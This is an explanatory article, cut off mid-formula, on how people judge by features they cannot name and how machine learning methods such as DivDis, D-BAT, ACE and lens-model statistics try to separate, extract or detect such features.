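# How machine learning systems can be made to use features that people rely on but cannot name

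## What does it mean to use a feature one cannot name?

People often judge well by properties they cannot describe. A radiologist may sense that a scan is abnormal before finding anything to point to, and a strong chess player may see that a position is bad without being able to say why. It is hard to make a computer judge by the same properties, because nobody can write them down for it.

Chick sexing is a much-discussed case. Male chicks are useless to egg producers, so workers sort the birds within hours of hatching by opening the vent and looking at a pinhead-sized bump. *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) reports that professionals sort 1,000 birds an hour with over 98% accuracy, looking at each for about half a second. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that expert sexers in many cases claim to have no idea how they decide; they look and see a male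 or a female. One sexer recalled a colleague saying, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel," a remark that *Thank God It's Sexy Friday*, in The Last Word on Nothing, repeats from Horsey's paper.

An input is whatever a person or system judges, here the sight of one chick's vent or a photograph of it. A feature is a property of the input that the person or system uses to judge it, such as the shape of the bump. A label is the answer that a person or a record gives for an input, here "male" or "female". A learned system gets labelled examples instead of instructions. In training, a computer adjusts the numbers inside the system, a little at a time, until the system's answers mostly match the labels. Through training, the system learns to encode each input as a list of numbers, called its representation, and it treats inputs with similar lists alike. Elicitation is any procedure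 for getting information from a person about the features they use, in words or otherwise, such as interviewing them or asking them to draw a circle on a picture.

An unnamed feature is one that affects a person's judgments but that the person cannot describe well enough for someone else to apply it. For example, a chick sexer who says "it just looks male" may be sincere, but a novice who hears this will sort chicks no better than before.

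### Four situations that look alike

Sometimes people can name a feature but do not know that it affects them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a mock consumer survey in which 52 passers-by chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings that were in fact identical. The passers-by preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when the interviewer asked about it directly.

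In other cases the person knows the feature and can pick out instances, but has no word for it. A decorator might recognise a certain shade between pink and purple on any chart but have no name that a colleague could use to find it.

Sometimes people have a word for a feature, but the word does not specify where the feature begins and ends. Some of the chick sexers in Biederman and Shiffrar's study described males as "round" and females as "pointy", which leaves open which part of a crowded picture should be round, and how round.

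A person may also be able to name a feature that the system's data do not contain. A sexer holding a live chick can vary the pressure of the fingers and watch the bump expand and contract, which Biederman and Shiffrar guessed helps with ambiguous birds. The technique can be explained in one sentence, but the explanation doesn't help a system that receives only still photographs, because they don't show movement.

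The passers-by, the decorator and the sexers with their "round" males all have a naming problem in a broad sense, because the feature is present in the input but nobody has a description that would convey it to someone else. They lack different parts of that description, so the remedies differ. Questioning the passers-by is close to useless, so an experimenter has to rearrange the stockings and watch what people choose. The decorator can sort samples or show a colleague where to look (an MIT experiment of 2026 worked with people's gaze). The word "round" has to be explained with borderline examples. The still photographs have a different problem. They lack data that no interview can supply, so someone has to film the bird. The two problems are easy to confuse because in both, an expert outperforms the system and cannot pass the advantage on to it. However, a statistical test can sometimes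 show that experts are using something outside the record.

### Knowing more than one can tell, and the reverse

The philosopher Michael Polanyi made the best-known statement of this general claim in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), where he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". The usual example is that a person can recognise an acquaintance's face among a million others but cannot say what arrangement of eyes, nose and mouth distinguishes it. Polanyi called such knowledge tacit, as opposed to explicit knowledge, which people can put into words.

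Polanyi's dictum concerns people who have no answer to give. Nisbett and Wilson studied people who answer readily but wrongly, and proposed the converse, that "we sometimes tell more than we can know". In one of their studies, 81 students memorised a list of word pairs, such as "ocean–moon", and later did a word-association task that included naming a detergent. The experimenters had chosen eight of the pairs to prompt particular answers, in this case "Tide", and these pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers on average, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, yet they almost never mentioned them when asked why they had given an answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. When asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third said that the pairs had probably influenced them. Even these reports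 look like guesses, because for some target words nobody reported an influence, and for others far more students reported one than the pairs could have influenced.

People also reported being influenced by things that had no detectable effect on them. The experimenters gave 152 students an episode from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown, and cut a passage about the messy crib from some copies. The cut made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported, yet 86% of those who had the passage said it had increased the impact.

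Nisbett and Wilson argue that people report their reasons by judging what would plausibly cause such a response, using theories they share with everyone around them, rather than by looking anything up in memory. A stocking's knit is a plausible reason for liking it, unlike its place on the table. The main evidence is that people who had only read a description of an experiment, or had been in a different condition of it, predicted much the same influences as the participants mistakenly reported. If participants could observe their own reasoning directly, their reports should have been more accurate than an outsider's guess.

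Polanyi's point is that people know more than they can tell. Elicitation is harder still when an expert names a plausible feature that plays no part in the judgment, because an interviewer does not notice this the way they would notice the expert falling silent.

Nisbett and Wilson conceded that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they added that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They also acknowledged that some other influence may often have mattered more than the one they manipulated, in which case a participant who named that influence was right. Some people, they said, may have denied the position effect to avoid looking silly. They also said that the studies do not show that people could never report accurately.

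*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) was the main reply, and it proposes a model of when reports are inaccurate. In the model, people can report what they are attending to at the moment, which is held in short-term memory. Someone who thinks aloud while solving a problem therefore gives a fairly direct trace of their thinking. Someone who must explain an action afterwards, but never attended to its cause, has no memory of the cause to retrieve and has to infer it. Ericsson and Simon attribute the inaccurate reports in the literature to questions that ask for this kind of explanation. The model also holds that people must translate non-verbal information into words before they can report it, and that describing it for someone else takes more work than making a private note, because the speaker has to find terms the other person will understand. Repetition also tends to make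 a mental process automatic, which leaves fewer intermediate states to report, and experts have had the most repetition.

Other critics challenged the evidence itself. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978, according to a summary on PhilArchive, that the original argument relied on inappropriate statistical tests and took a form that no result could refute. Adair and Spinner, in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), called the review of earlier research selective and thought participants might have been responding to what the experimenters seemed to expect. The dispute continues. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study tests people's knowledge of the causes of a decision process rather than their awareness of the process. Morris, Carlson and colleagues, in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), ran five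 studies in which people chose between options with several attributes, such as homes to rent, and then described how they had chosen. The researchers used computational models to infer each person's actual process from their choices. Participants' accuracy varied considerably but was often high, and higher than a sample of decision scientists had predicted.

These results conflict less than the tone of the debate suggests. People choosing a rental home weigh attributes that already have names, such as rent and size, and are presumably attending to them, whereas the stocking shoppers never attended to position. A perceptual feature that an expert applies in half a second seems more like the position of the stockings than the rent of a flat. Interviewing the expert is therefore a poor way to find it, although what the expert says is still worth checking against what the expert does.

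### A feature that nobody had named for the novice

Biederman and Shiffrar checked this for chick sexing. Biederman had looked at a published figure of 18 chick vents on and off for almost two decades without finding what distinguished the males from the females, and nearly all the other psychologists he asked had failed too. He and Shiffrar then watched Heimer Carlson, who had sexed some 55 million chicks over 50 years, at work and asked him to circle the critical area in each of the 18 pictures.

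Carlson could do that. The researchers examined the areas he circled and saw that the bump was convex in males and flat or concave in females. When they showed him a sketch, he agreed that this difference was diagnostic. Most of the verbal description therefore came from the researchers, working from the location the expert had pointed out.

Thirty-six students and academics with no experience of chick sexing then sorted the pictures, as a test of whether the description was useful to others. Half of them spent about a minute reading a single sheet that explained where to look and what shapes to look for, and everyone sorted the pictures again in a new order. Accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84% among those who read the sheet and fell from 59.0% to 54.1% among the others. Five professional sexers averaged 72% on the same pictures.

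The pattern of errors is better evidence than the scores. Across the 18 pictures, the correlation between the novices' accuracy and the professionals' was .21 before the instruction and .82 after it. The instructed novices were now failing on the same pictures as the professionals, which suggests that they had learned something close to the professionals' own feature rather than some other rule that happens to work.

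A minute's reading does not make someone a chick sexer. The professionals, who claimed a best accuracy of over 99% on the job, were tested on pictures from a set that showed rare and difficult types. They had never seen pictures of this kind and could not handle the birds. When the pictures are weighted by how common each type is, the professionals' expected score rises to 84.1% and the instructed novices' to 89.8%. Biederman and Shiffrar thought it highly unlikely that their trainees could match professionals at work, where handling the chick is a separate skill. Sexers said that they needed 2.4 months on average to reach 95% accuracy and then between two and six years to reach their best, much of it spent learning extremely rare "types" that the rule does not cover because the usual contour does not show. The telling detail in those birds differs from type to type.

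Still, a large part of a skill that its practitioners call intuition fit on one sheet of paper. None of the sexers recalled seeing a simple diagram of the difference during training. They had been unable to name the feature mostly because nobody had yet found the right description and given it to beginners. One success with a single two-way contrast of shape doesn't establish how often this is true of other skills.

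### What a name does for a learner

A name helps people pass a feature on, and it also seems to help them find the feature in the first place. Zettersten and Lupyan (2020), in *Finding categories through words*, tested this in seven experiments in which people learned to sort unfamiliar items into two groups. In the first, 50 people saw circles made up of three colours. One colour always indicated the group, and the other two did so 75% of the time. Half the participants saw colours that were easy to name, such as blue and orange, and the rest saw colours that were hard to name. The rule had the same structure in both conditions.

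To measure nameability, Zettersten and Lupyan took almost three million answers from an online survey in which people had typed names for colours. For each colour they computed Simpson's diversity index, which ecologists use for counting species:

D = Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / N(N − 1)

Here N is the number of answers and nᵢ the number of people who gave the i-th name. D is the chance that two answers picked at random agree. If six people say "red" and four say "pink", D is (30 + 12)/90, or 0.47. If six say "red" and the other four each say something different, D falls to 30/90, or 0.33, although "red" is just as popular. The index measures agreement in a group, so a colour could score low even if every individual had a ready name for it. However, Zettersten and Lupyan cite evidence that when a group disagrees on a name, individuals usually find naming hard too.

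People learned the categories faster and more accurately when the colours were easy to name. In the first experiment the effect was d = 1.01, meaning that the two groups' averages were about one standard deviation apart (researchers conventionally call 0.8 large). Because easily named colours such as blue and orange might also be easier to tell apart, the researchers matched the overall distances between the colours from the start, and in a second experiment they also matched the pair that distinguished the categories. The effect was then 0.62, with a wide margin of uncertainty. The tightest control used tangram figures, where the easy and hard items were the same shapes in a different rotation, and it produced the smallest effect, 0.46. Across all seven experiments the effect ranged from 0.46 to 1.12. A follow-up, *Nameability Supports Rule-Based Category Learning* (2023), found an effect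 of 1.06 in 90 adults and a weaker one, 0.57 in the last block of training, in 97 children aged four to six. The children who knew more of the difficult colour words did better with the difficult colours.

Zettersten and Lupyan suggest that a short name makes a hypothesis easy to pose. A learner can quickly think of and test "it is about redness", but may never think of "it is about that pinkish-purplish colour". Researchers dispute whether language itself causes the effect. *The language network is not engaged in object categorization* rejects a related claim, and points out that in one sorting task used to support that claim, people have to read or hear the category's name before they begin, so the task involves language from the start. Either way, people are slower to learn a rule when its features are hard to name. This probably affects interviews too, because an expert searching for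 reasons will think of the nameable ones first, and so will the interviewer, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Why interviews held up the expert systems

Engineers ran into these problems in the 1970s and 1980s when they built expert systems, programs that reasoned from large collections of if-then rules. The rules came mostly from interviews with specialists, which were so slow that the process became known as the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. A program can use a rule only if it can check the rule's condition. It can't check "If the bump is round, the chick is male" until somebody specifies which bump and how round. When experts could not say, the program lacked a rule. When they offered a plausible theory in place of the real feature, the program had a faulty rule, which engineers discovered only when it gave wrong answers. Rare cases added more work, because each type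 with its own telling detail needs its own rule. One of Biederman and Shiffrar's chick sexers counted 45 types of each sex, and another had heard of over a thousand.

An essay in Communications of the ACM describes Polanyi's dictum as a common summary of the main obstacle for early artificial intelligence, especially in perception. Once the internet had made labelled pictures and recordings plentiful, engineers got past this obstacle by training systems on examples instead of writing rules, and the expert had only to supply the answers. The essay criticizes the spread of this approach to tasks where people do have explicit knowledge, citing a system that learned Rubik's Cube from billions of examples even though the puzzle's rules are simple. Chick sexers also learned from something like labelled examples, sorting live birds and having an expert check the results. Biederman and Shiffrar suspected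 that pictures with the critical features marked would have saved them a good deal of training time.

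## Why do people's labels not tell a system which features to use?

An expert can label examples for a system without explaining their answers. Because the labels record only the answers and not the reasons for them, several rules can fit the training data equally well. Researchers call this underspecification.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, illustrate it with cows and camels. Suppose that the training data are 100 photographs of cows on grass and 100 photographs of camels on sand. A system could learn to detect cows, or it could learn to detect grass and answer "cow" whenever it finds some. Both rules give the right label for all 200 photographs. They differ only on combinations that the training data lack:

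| Photograph | Cow detector's answer | Grass detector's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | cow | cow |
| Camel on sand | camel | camel |
| Cow on sand | cow | camel |
| Camel on grass | camel | cow |

If the labellers cared about the animals, the cow detector scores 100% on a test of 50 cows on sand and 50 camels on grass, and the grass detector scores 0%. The scores would be reversed if the labellers cared about the ground instead, and the 200 labels are consistent with both possibilities.

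### Why more data of the same kind does not help

Another 100,000 photographs won't help if every cow is still on grass and every camel on sand. A rule based on the animal and a rule based on the background predict the same label for each new photograph, so the photographs are not evidence for one rule over the other. Holding back some of the photographs as a test doesn't help either, because both rules score 100% on those too.

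Lee and colleagues put this formally. Let p be the source of the data, F the set of rules that the system could learn, and L_p(f) the average error of rule f on data from p. The near-optimal rules are those whose error is no greater than some small number ε:

F^ε = { f ∈ F : L_p(f) ≤ ε }

Any two rules in this set give nearly identical answers on data from p, so no sample from p, however large, can separate them. A larger sample eliminates rules that fitted the first 200 photographs by luck, such as one that depends on a smudge in the corner, but it does not eliminate the grass detector, which did not fit by luck. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) describes the same situation in terms of features: if the object and the background leave similar signatures in the data, a system cannot learn from the data that it should ignore the background.

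If five of the 100 cows stood on sand, the grass detector would get 195 of the 200 photographs right, or 97.5%, and the cow detector would be measurably better. According to Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, most earlier work on the problem relies on exceptions like these and gives them extra weight in training. This is impossible when the pattern has no exceptions.

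Lee and colleagues cite a collection of chest X-rays in which many images of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat it. A system trained on these images can learn to detect the drain, and then does worse on untreated patients. More careful labelling would not prevent this, because "collapsed lung" is also the right label for a treated patient.

Once somebody has noticed the drains, the fairly obvious remedy is to collect scans of collapsed lungs without them. The remedy is much less obvious when nobody can name the feature that should decide the answer. A radiologist who only senses that a scan is abnormal cannot tell the developer which scans would separate that feature from everything that usually appears with it.

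### Why training tends to favour the simpler feature

The cow detector and the grass detector both fit the data, so which one the system learns depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of a learning procedure to arrive at some rules rather than others. The colour of a few pixels is enough to detect grass, whereas cows come in many poses and sizes, so small adjustments towards using the grass will usually reduce errors sooner. Once the system gets nearly all the answers right, little error remains to drive the learning of a second feature.

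*Agree to Disagree*, which introduces a method called D-BAT, describes how training favours simple features even when they are spurious, meaning they predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere, and how it uses only a small subset of the predictive features available. In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) give the example of a classifier (a system that sorts inputs into groups) trained on wolves in snow and foxes on grass, which might learn only to tell white from green.

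Lee and colleagues tested the bias with inputs that each joined an image of a handwritten digit to a small photograph of a vehicle. In training, a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. In the test, the digits and vehicles occurred in all combinations, and the right answer depended on the vehicle. Ordinary training and two methods designed to resist shortcuts did no better than guessing, which would score 50%, the same as a system that relied on the digit alone.

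### Training two classifiers and asking about the conflicts

Stuart Armstrong, Rebecca Gorman and colleagues at Aligned AI, a company in Oxford, have worked on this problem under the name "concept extrapolation". Franklin and colleagues define it as safely extending a concept, feature or goal from the context in which it was defined to a more general one. One of their examples is death, which people used to define as the stopping of the heart. That definition worked because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain always occurred together. Then medicine advanced until a person whose heart had stopped could be up and about the next day, and the definition had to change to brain death. A police robot using the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. Armstrong's group uses the term "model splintering" for this kind of separation between features that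 used to occur together.

The proposal for classifiers is to keep training from settling on a single rule. The developer trains two classifiers that both fit the labels but disagree on some unlabelled inputs, then asks a person about a few of those inputs. Unlabelled photographs are easy to collect because nobody has to judge them, but some must show cows on sand or camels on grass.

The method in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, DivDis for short, comes from a separate group at Stanford and works in this way. One network turns each photograph into a representation, and two or more small classifiers, called heads, each derive an answer from it. Training makes the following sum, the loss, as small as possible:

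Σᵢ L_xent(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ)

Here fᵢ is the i-th head, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that the developer sets. L_xent is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly a head's answers match the labels. It uses the labelled photographs and keeps every head accurate on them.

The middle term uses the unlabelled photographs. It is the mutual information between two heads, or how much one head's answer reveals about the other's:

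L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) = D_KL( p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) ‖ p(ŷᵢ) ⊗ p(ŷⱼ) )

Here ŷᵢ is the answer of head i. The first distribution in the brackets gives how often each pair of answers occurs, and the second gives how often it would occur if the heads were unrelated. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions are.

With 100 unlabelled photographs, 25 of each combination in the table, the mutual information is 1 bit if both heads detect grass, because each head's answer determines the other's. If one head detects grass and the other detects cows, each of the four possible pairs of answers occurs 25 times, so neither answer gives any information about the other and the mutual information is 0. The loss is therefore lower when the heads use different features. Penalising agreement would not be enough, because one head could use the same feature as the other and give the opposite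 answer on every unlabelled photograph. Mutual information is as high for exact opposites as for exact copies, so the loss penalises both.

A head could also bring the mutual information down to 0 by answering "cow" for every unlabelled photograph, because its answers would then reveal nothing about the other head's. L_reg = D_KL( p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y) ) prevents this by penalising each head when the proportions of its answers differ from those the developer expects, such as half cows and half camels.

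Once the heads are trained, a person labels a few of the unlabelled photographs on which their answers differ most, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most of these right. Lee and colleagues tried this on photographs of water birds and land birds, after removing every training example with a mismatched background. They scored each method on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. DivDis reached 82.4%, against 34.8% for a pair of networks trained independently. Having a person choose between the independent networks raised their score only to 36.0%, because a person's labels can only select among features the networks have already learned. On the digits and vehicles, DivDis scored over 75%, and a single label was enough to find the better head.

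The person who labels a cow on sand does not have to mention grass, or even notice that grass was the issue. The method separates features without naming them, so it could in principle work for features that nobody can name. For example, a chick sexer could choose between two classifiers by sorting the chicks that they classify differently.

Those chicks may well be unusual, however, and experts make more mistakes on unusual cases. If a sexer got 72% of the conflicting chicks right, as the professionals did with Biederman and Shiffrar's pictures, a single answer would select the wrong classifier 28% of the time. The majority of 15 answers would select the wrong one about 3% of the time if the mistakes were independent. They would not be independent if the sexer sometimes relied on the same shortcut as one of the classifiers.

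Lee and colleagues also describe a way to choose a head without new labels. They made an attention map for each head, here a picture of which parts of the input influenced its answer. One head had used the digit and the other the vehicle, so anyone who knew that the vehicle mattered could choose the right head by looking at the maps for a single training image. This method requires somebody who can recognise the right region, as Heimer Carlson could when he circled the critical part of each chick.

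### Smiling faces marked HAPPY or SAD

In AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes a benchmark that Aligned AI built for the approach, using images of faces with words written across them. In the labelled images, every smiling face carries the word HAPPY and every unsmiling one the word SAD. The unlabelled images include all four combinations of expression and word, with no indication of which image shows which. A method has to produce one classifier for the expression and one for the word. Two copies of a perfect word detector would average 75% on a balanced test (100% for the word and 50% for the expression), so only a higher score suggests that a method has learned both features.

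The difficulty depends on the mix rate, the share of unlabelled images in which the word and the face conflict. DivDis tended to work best at a mix rate of around 50%. Aligned AI reported that its method, unpublished at the time, scored 92.5% at a mix rate of only 10%, and averaged 0.903 out of a possible 1 over mix rates from 0% to 30%. The company designed both the test and the method, so these figures are less informative than an outsider's would be.

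Low mix rates matter because conflicts are often rare outside a laboratory. They are hard for DivDis because its loss penalises mutual information between the classifiers. At a mix rate of 10%, a perfect expression classifier and a perfect word classifier agree on 90% of the unlabelled images, so their mutual information is about 0.53 bits. DivDis's loss would be lower if the two disagreed more often than they should. More generally, Daniels and colleagues show that DivDis's loss is lowest for the right classifiers only when the two features are unrelated in the unlabelled data, and D-BAT's only when they conflict on every input.

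Their own method, ACE, which Armstrong and Gorman helped to develop, requires less disagreement. The developer sets a minimum mix rate, say 10%. At each step, ACE selects that share of the unlabelled images, taking those on which the heads are already most likely to disagree, and trains the heads to disagree more confidently on them without forcing disagreement on the rest. Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six sets of images and texts. With the minimum set to 10%, ACE was the best method when the true mix rate was 10%, but its accuracy fell as the true rate rose. With the minimum set to 50%, it was best at 50% and above but did poorly below that. So developers still need a rough idea of how often the features conflict, which Daniels and colleagues propose estimating from the loss on held-out data.

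### When separating the features fails

None of these methods can work if the features never conflict in the unlabelled data. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, tested DivDis and D-BAT on digits joined to vehicles while varying how often the two conflicted. Each method worked best at a particular rate of conflict, and accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points away from it. The researchers point out that accuracy should be no better than chance when there are no conflicts. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a way to train disagreeing classifiers without a separate unlabelled collection, but choosing between two rules still requires some input on which they differ. When people cannot name a feature, they also struggle to check whether a collection contains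 such inputs, because they cannot say what to look for.

Labels also fail to single out a feature when many features occur together. In Armstrong's example, each labelled image shows one handwritten digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit. But every piece of every digit, such as the upper left curve of a zero, also predicts the label, so the images contain hundreds of usable features. In his account, the unlabelled data determine which features vary separately. The useful distinction is between upper and lower if the unlabelled images pair zeros with ones, and between left and right if they join the left half of one digit to the right half of the other.

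A flexible network can fit the training labels and still give any answers at all on new inputs. For 100 new photographs with two possible answers each, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sets of answers. Benoit and colleagues prove that 199 classifiers could all fit the training data, with no two agreeing on more than half of those 100 photographs and none doing better than chance on them.

DivDis and D-BAT often find a useful rule with only two heads. Benoit and colleagues conclude that diversity alone cannot explain this and that the network's inductive bias must also contribute. On the bird photographs and on a second set of household objects, replacing the best network with the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. Adding heads did not recover the loss. With the second-best networks on the birds, D-BAT stayed at 57.1% whether it had two heads or five, and DivDis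 stayed between 48.4% and 51.7%.

A medical scan is probably more like the stacked digits than the cows, because it reflects the patient's age and position, the scanner and the disease all at once. Two heads might separate the scanner's effects from everything else and leave the radiologist's unnamed feature mixed with the rest.

### Do capable systems acquire human features anyway?

If 10³⁰ sets of answers are possible, it is surprising that the heads ever detect things people recognise, such as birds and backgrounds. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, offers a general explanation called the natural abstractions hypothesis. Most details of an object, such as the position of each hair on a cow, make no difference to anything far away from it, but a few properties do. The hypothesis is that a wide range of learners predicting the same world will therefore come to use roughly the same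 high-level concepts. If this is right, a sufficiently capable system already has features close to the human ones, and people only need a few examples to show which one they mean.

Daniels and colleagues use this hypothesis to justify part of their method. Inputs tend to form clusters in a representation, and ACE tends to place the boundary between its two answers in the sparse regions between clusters. This helps only if human concepts also divide the inputs in those regions.

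Armstrong argues that, given videos of happy people, it would not be hard for a system with a good model of the world to arrive at the idea that there are real people who are sometimes happy, because this idea fits the videos far more easily than an unrelated one, such as the movement of stock prices. He strongly believes this but says he has not proven it. But he also thinks that a concept can be extended in more than one legitimate way. The everyday notion of temperature led to both a definition in physics and a science of how warm things feel, and no amount of data would be enough to determine which is the real successor.

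Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) are more doubtful. They argue in *Concept Alignment* that a system can share our words without sharing our concepts. One of their examples is a classifier that learned to apply the word "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures. They draw on the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who imagined a linguist watching a speaker of an unknown language point towards a rabbit and say "gavagai". The word could mean a rabbit, a stage in a rabbit's life or an undetached part of a rabbit, and Quine argued that all of these would fit whatever evidence the linguist collected. The evidence underspecifies the word's meaning, just as labels underspecify which features a system should use.

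Yet people learn what "rabbit" means from a handful of examples, so they must share some bias towards whole animals. If that bias comes from the world, because whole rabbits move and get eaten as units, a capable system should acquire it too. Rane and colleagues instead emphasise that people share similar bodies, senses, social lives and language. A system without that background could predict just as well using different features.

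The evidence is mixed, and little of it tests the hypothesis directly. Daniels and colleagues report in its favour that ACE's heads came to match meaningful human concepts on a range of image and language tasks. But they had built these tasks around two clear human concepts, and they used the correct answers to decide which head to compare with which concept. They also cite the Platonic representation hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that neural networks represent inputs in increasingly similar ways as they grow more capable. Even if that is true, networks could grow more like one another without growing more like people, and some more accurate vision models attend to images in less human-like ways. Rane and colleagues add that even if a system arranges inputs much as a person does, this does not guarantee that it uses a concept as a person would.

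One experiment by Benoit and colleagues counts against the idea that a single set of features is natural for every learner. They took two rules for sorting photographs, one that a plain network tends to learn and one that a network designed for images tends to learn. Both rules matched the training labels perfectly, but neither was the rule the researchers wanted. They then ran D-BAT with two different unlabelled collections. With one collection, the plain network scored 89.2% and the image network 56.7%. With the other, they scored 55.4% and 77.0% respectively. The training data were the same throughout, so the difference came from what each network tended to learn first and how that related to the unlabelled photographs. A defender of natural abstractions can reply that these were small networks trained on small pictures, and that the hypothesis concerns capable systems with broad experience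 of the world.

That reply is more convincing for cows than for the features that experts cannot name. Cows appear in many photographs and sentences, and almost everything people do with them depends on their being cows, so representing cows is useful in many ways to a system trained on a lot of text and images. Representing the contour of a bump on a day-old chick is useful in far fewer. A system trained on enough labelled chicks might well learn the contour, because it predicts the chick's sex. But there would be only a few examples of each rare type, which sexers take years to learn, and several rules would probably fit those examples equally well.

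## How can one detect a feature that nobody has named?

An expert who cannot explain a judgment may be using a valid feature that has no name, or may only be guessing. If the right answers later become known, statistics can help tell which. Suppose two patients have identical hospital records, a doctor admits one and sends the other home, and the admitted patient turns out to be the one who was seriously ill. One such case could be luck, but if it happens with many such pairs, the doctor is probably using something the records do not contain.

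Psychologists developed a way to measure people's reliance on unnamed features in the 1960s, and computer scientists and doctors published a more direct test in 2023.

### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik compared judging something to viewing it through a lens. In an example from the Brunswik Society (2025), the lens is made up of today's temperature and rainfall, which a person uses to predict the weather even though both are imperfect indicators of it.

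To turn this into numbers, researchers fit two formulas to the same recorded features. One predicts the outcome, Y_e, and the other predicts the judge's answers, Y_s:

Y_e = Σⱼ β_e,j Xⱼ + ε_e

Y_s = Σⱼ β_s,j Xⱼ + ε_s

Here Xⱼ is the j-th recorded feature, each β is a weight, and the ε terms are residuals, meaning whatever the weighted features don't account for. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) gives the example of physicians who examined biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and estimated how long each patient would survive. The features were characteristics of the slides, and the outcome was how many months the patient actually lived.

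The lens model equation, from 1964, divides the judge's accuracy into two parts:

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√((1 − R_e²)(1 − R_s²))

All five terms are correlations:

- r_a, called achievement, is the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes.
- R_e is the correlation between the outcomes and the first formula's predictions. It measures how predictable the outcome is from the recorded features.
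- R_s is the correlation between the judgments and the second formula's predictions. It measures how consistently the judge applies the same weights.
- G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is high when the judge gives the features roughly the weights they deserve.
- C is the correlation between the two sets of residuals.

Suppose that R_e is 0.7, R_s is 0.8 and G is 0.9 for a physician. The recorded features then account for an achievement of 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.504. If the physician achieves 0.60, the other 0.096 must come from the second part of the equation. The square root in that part is √(0.51 × 0.36), or about 0.43, so C is about 0.22.

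A positive C means that when the physician is more pessimistic about a patient than the recorded features predict, the patient also tends to do worse than those features predict. The physician may therefore have noticed something valid that was not recorded.

However, the formulas only add up weighted features, and an expert who combines the same features in another way will also have a positive C. Suppose an illness is dangerous only when a patient has exactly one of two symptoms, and all four combinations are equally common. No weighted sum of the two symptoms predicts the danger, so R_e is 0. A doctor who knows the rule is right every time, and C is 1, although both symptoms are in the record and the doctor could state the rule in a sentence. Researchers can rule out this explanation by adding the combination to both formulas, but they can't try every combination of a long list of features.

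C can also be too low. If an unnamed feature usually occurs together with a recorded one, the formulas attribute the unnamed feature's effect to the recorded one.

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in the working paper *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined results from 259 judgment tasks in 78 studies, with almost 320,000 judgments. The average C was only 0.05. Many of the papers gave no value for C, and Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was 0 in those cases, which was reasonable for laboratory tasks in which the experimenters had generated the outcomes from a formula. C averaged 0.17 in tasks with expert judges and 0.03 in tasks with novices. It was also higher when judges had to find the features themselves (0.13) than when the experimenter gave them the values (0.03). Karelaia and Hogarth took this second difference as a sign that the judges were relying on information the investigators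 had left out.

These differences are in the direction one would expect if experts use unnamed features, but they are small. At the average R_e and R_s in the expert tasks, a C of 0.17 adds only about 0.06 to achievement. Kaufmann and colleagues cite an average C of 0.08 and omit it from their analysis because it is so small.

### When a formula beats the expert it copies

The second formula, which predicts the judge's answers, can also replace the judge. Its expected achievement is G·R_e, because it always applies the same weights and so has an R_s of 1. Across Karelaia and Hogarth's tasks, this averaged 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the judges. Researchers call this replacement "bootstrapping". Kaufmann and colleagues trace the idea to the psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 compared clinical psychologists' predictions with those of equations.

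A formula that copies an expert can be more accurate than the expert. In the example above, the formula would achieve 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63, while the physician achieves 0.60. The formula leaves out whatever produced the C of 0.22, but it also leaves out the physician's inconsistency, which reduced accuracy more than the extra information raised it. The physician would need a C of about 0.3 to do better than the formula.

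Kaufmann and colleagues found that the formulas' advantage grew when they corrected 31 studies for problems such as measurement error. Karelaia and Hogarth found that the advantage was smaller when the judges had more expertise or had to find the features themselves, the same conditions in which C was higher. They also warn that formulas need to be tested on new cases, and their figures come from the cases used to fit the formulas.

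A system trained on an expert's labels may be more accurate than the expert, because it averages out the expert's lapses, and still lack a valid feature that the expert uses. Comparing their accuracy will not reveal the missing feature.

### Swapping the experts' predictions

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, therefore ask whether an expert's predictions add anything to the recorded features, however accurate they are overall. Their test needs no formula for the expert or for the outcome. Let X be the recorded features, Y the outcome and Ŷ the expert's prediction. The test tries to reject the following hypothesis:

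H₀: Y ⫫ Ŷ | X

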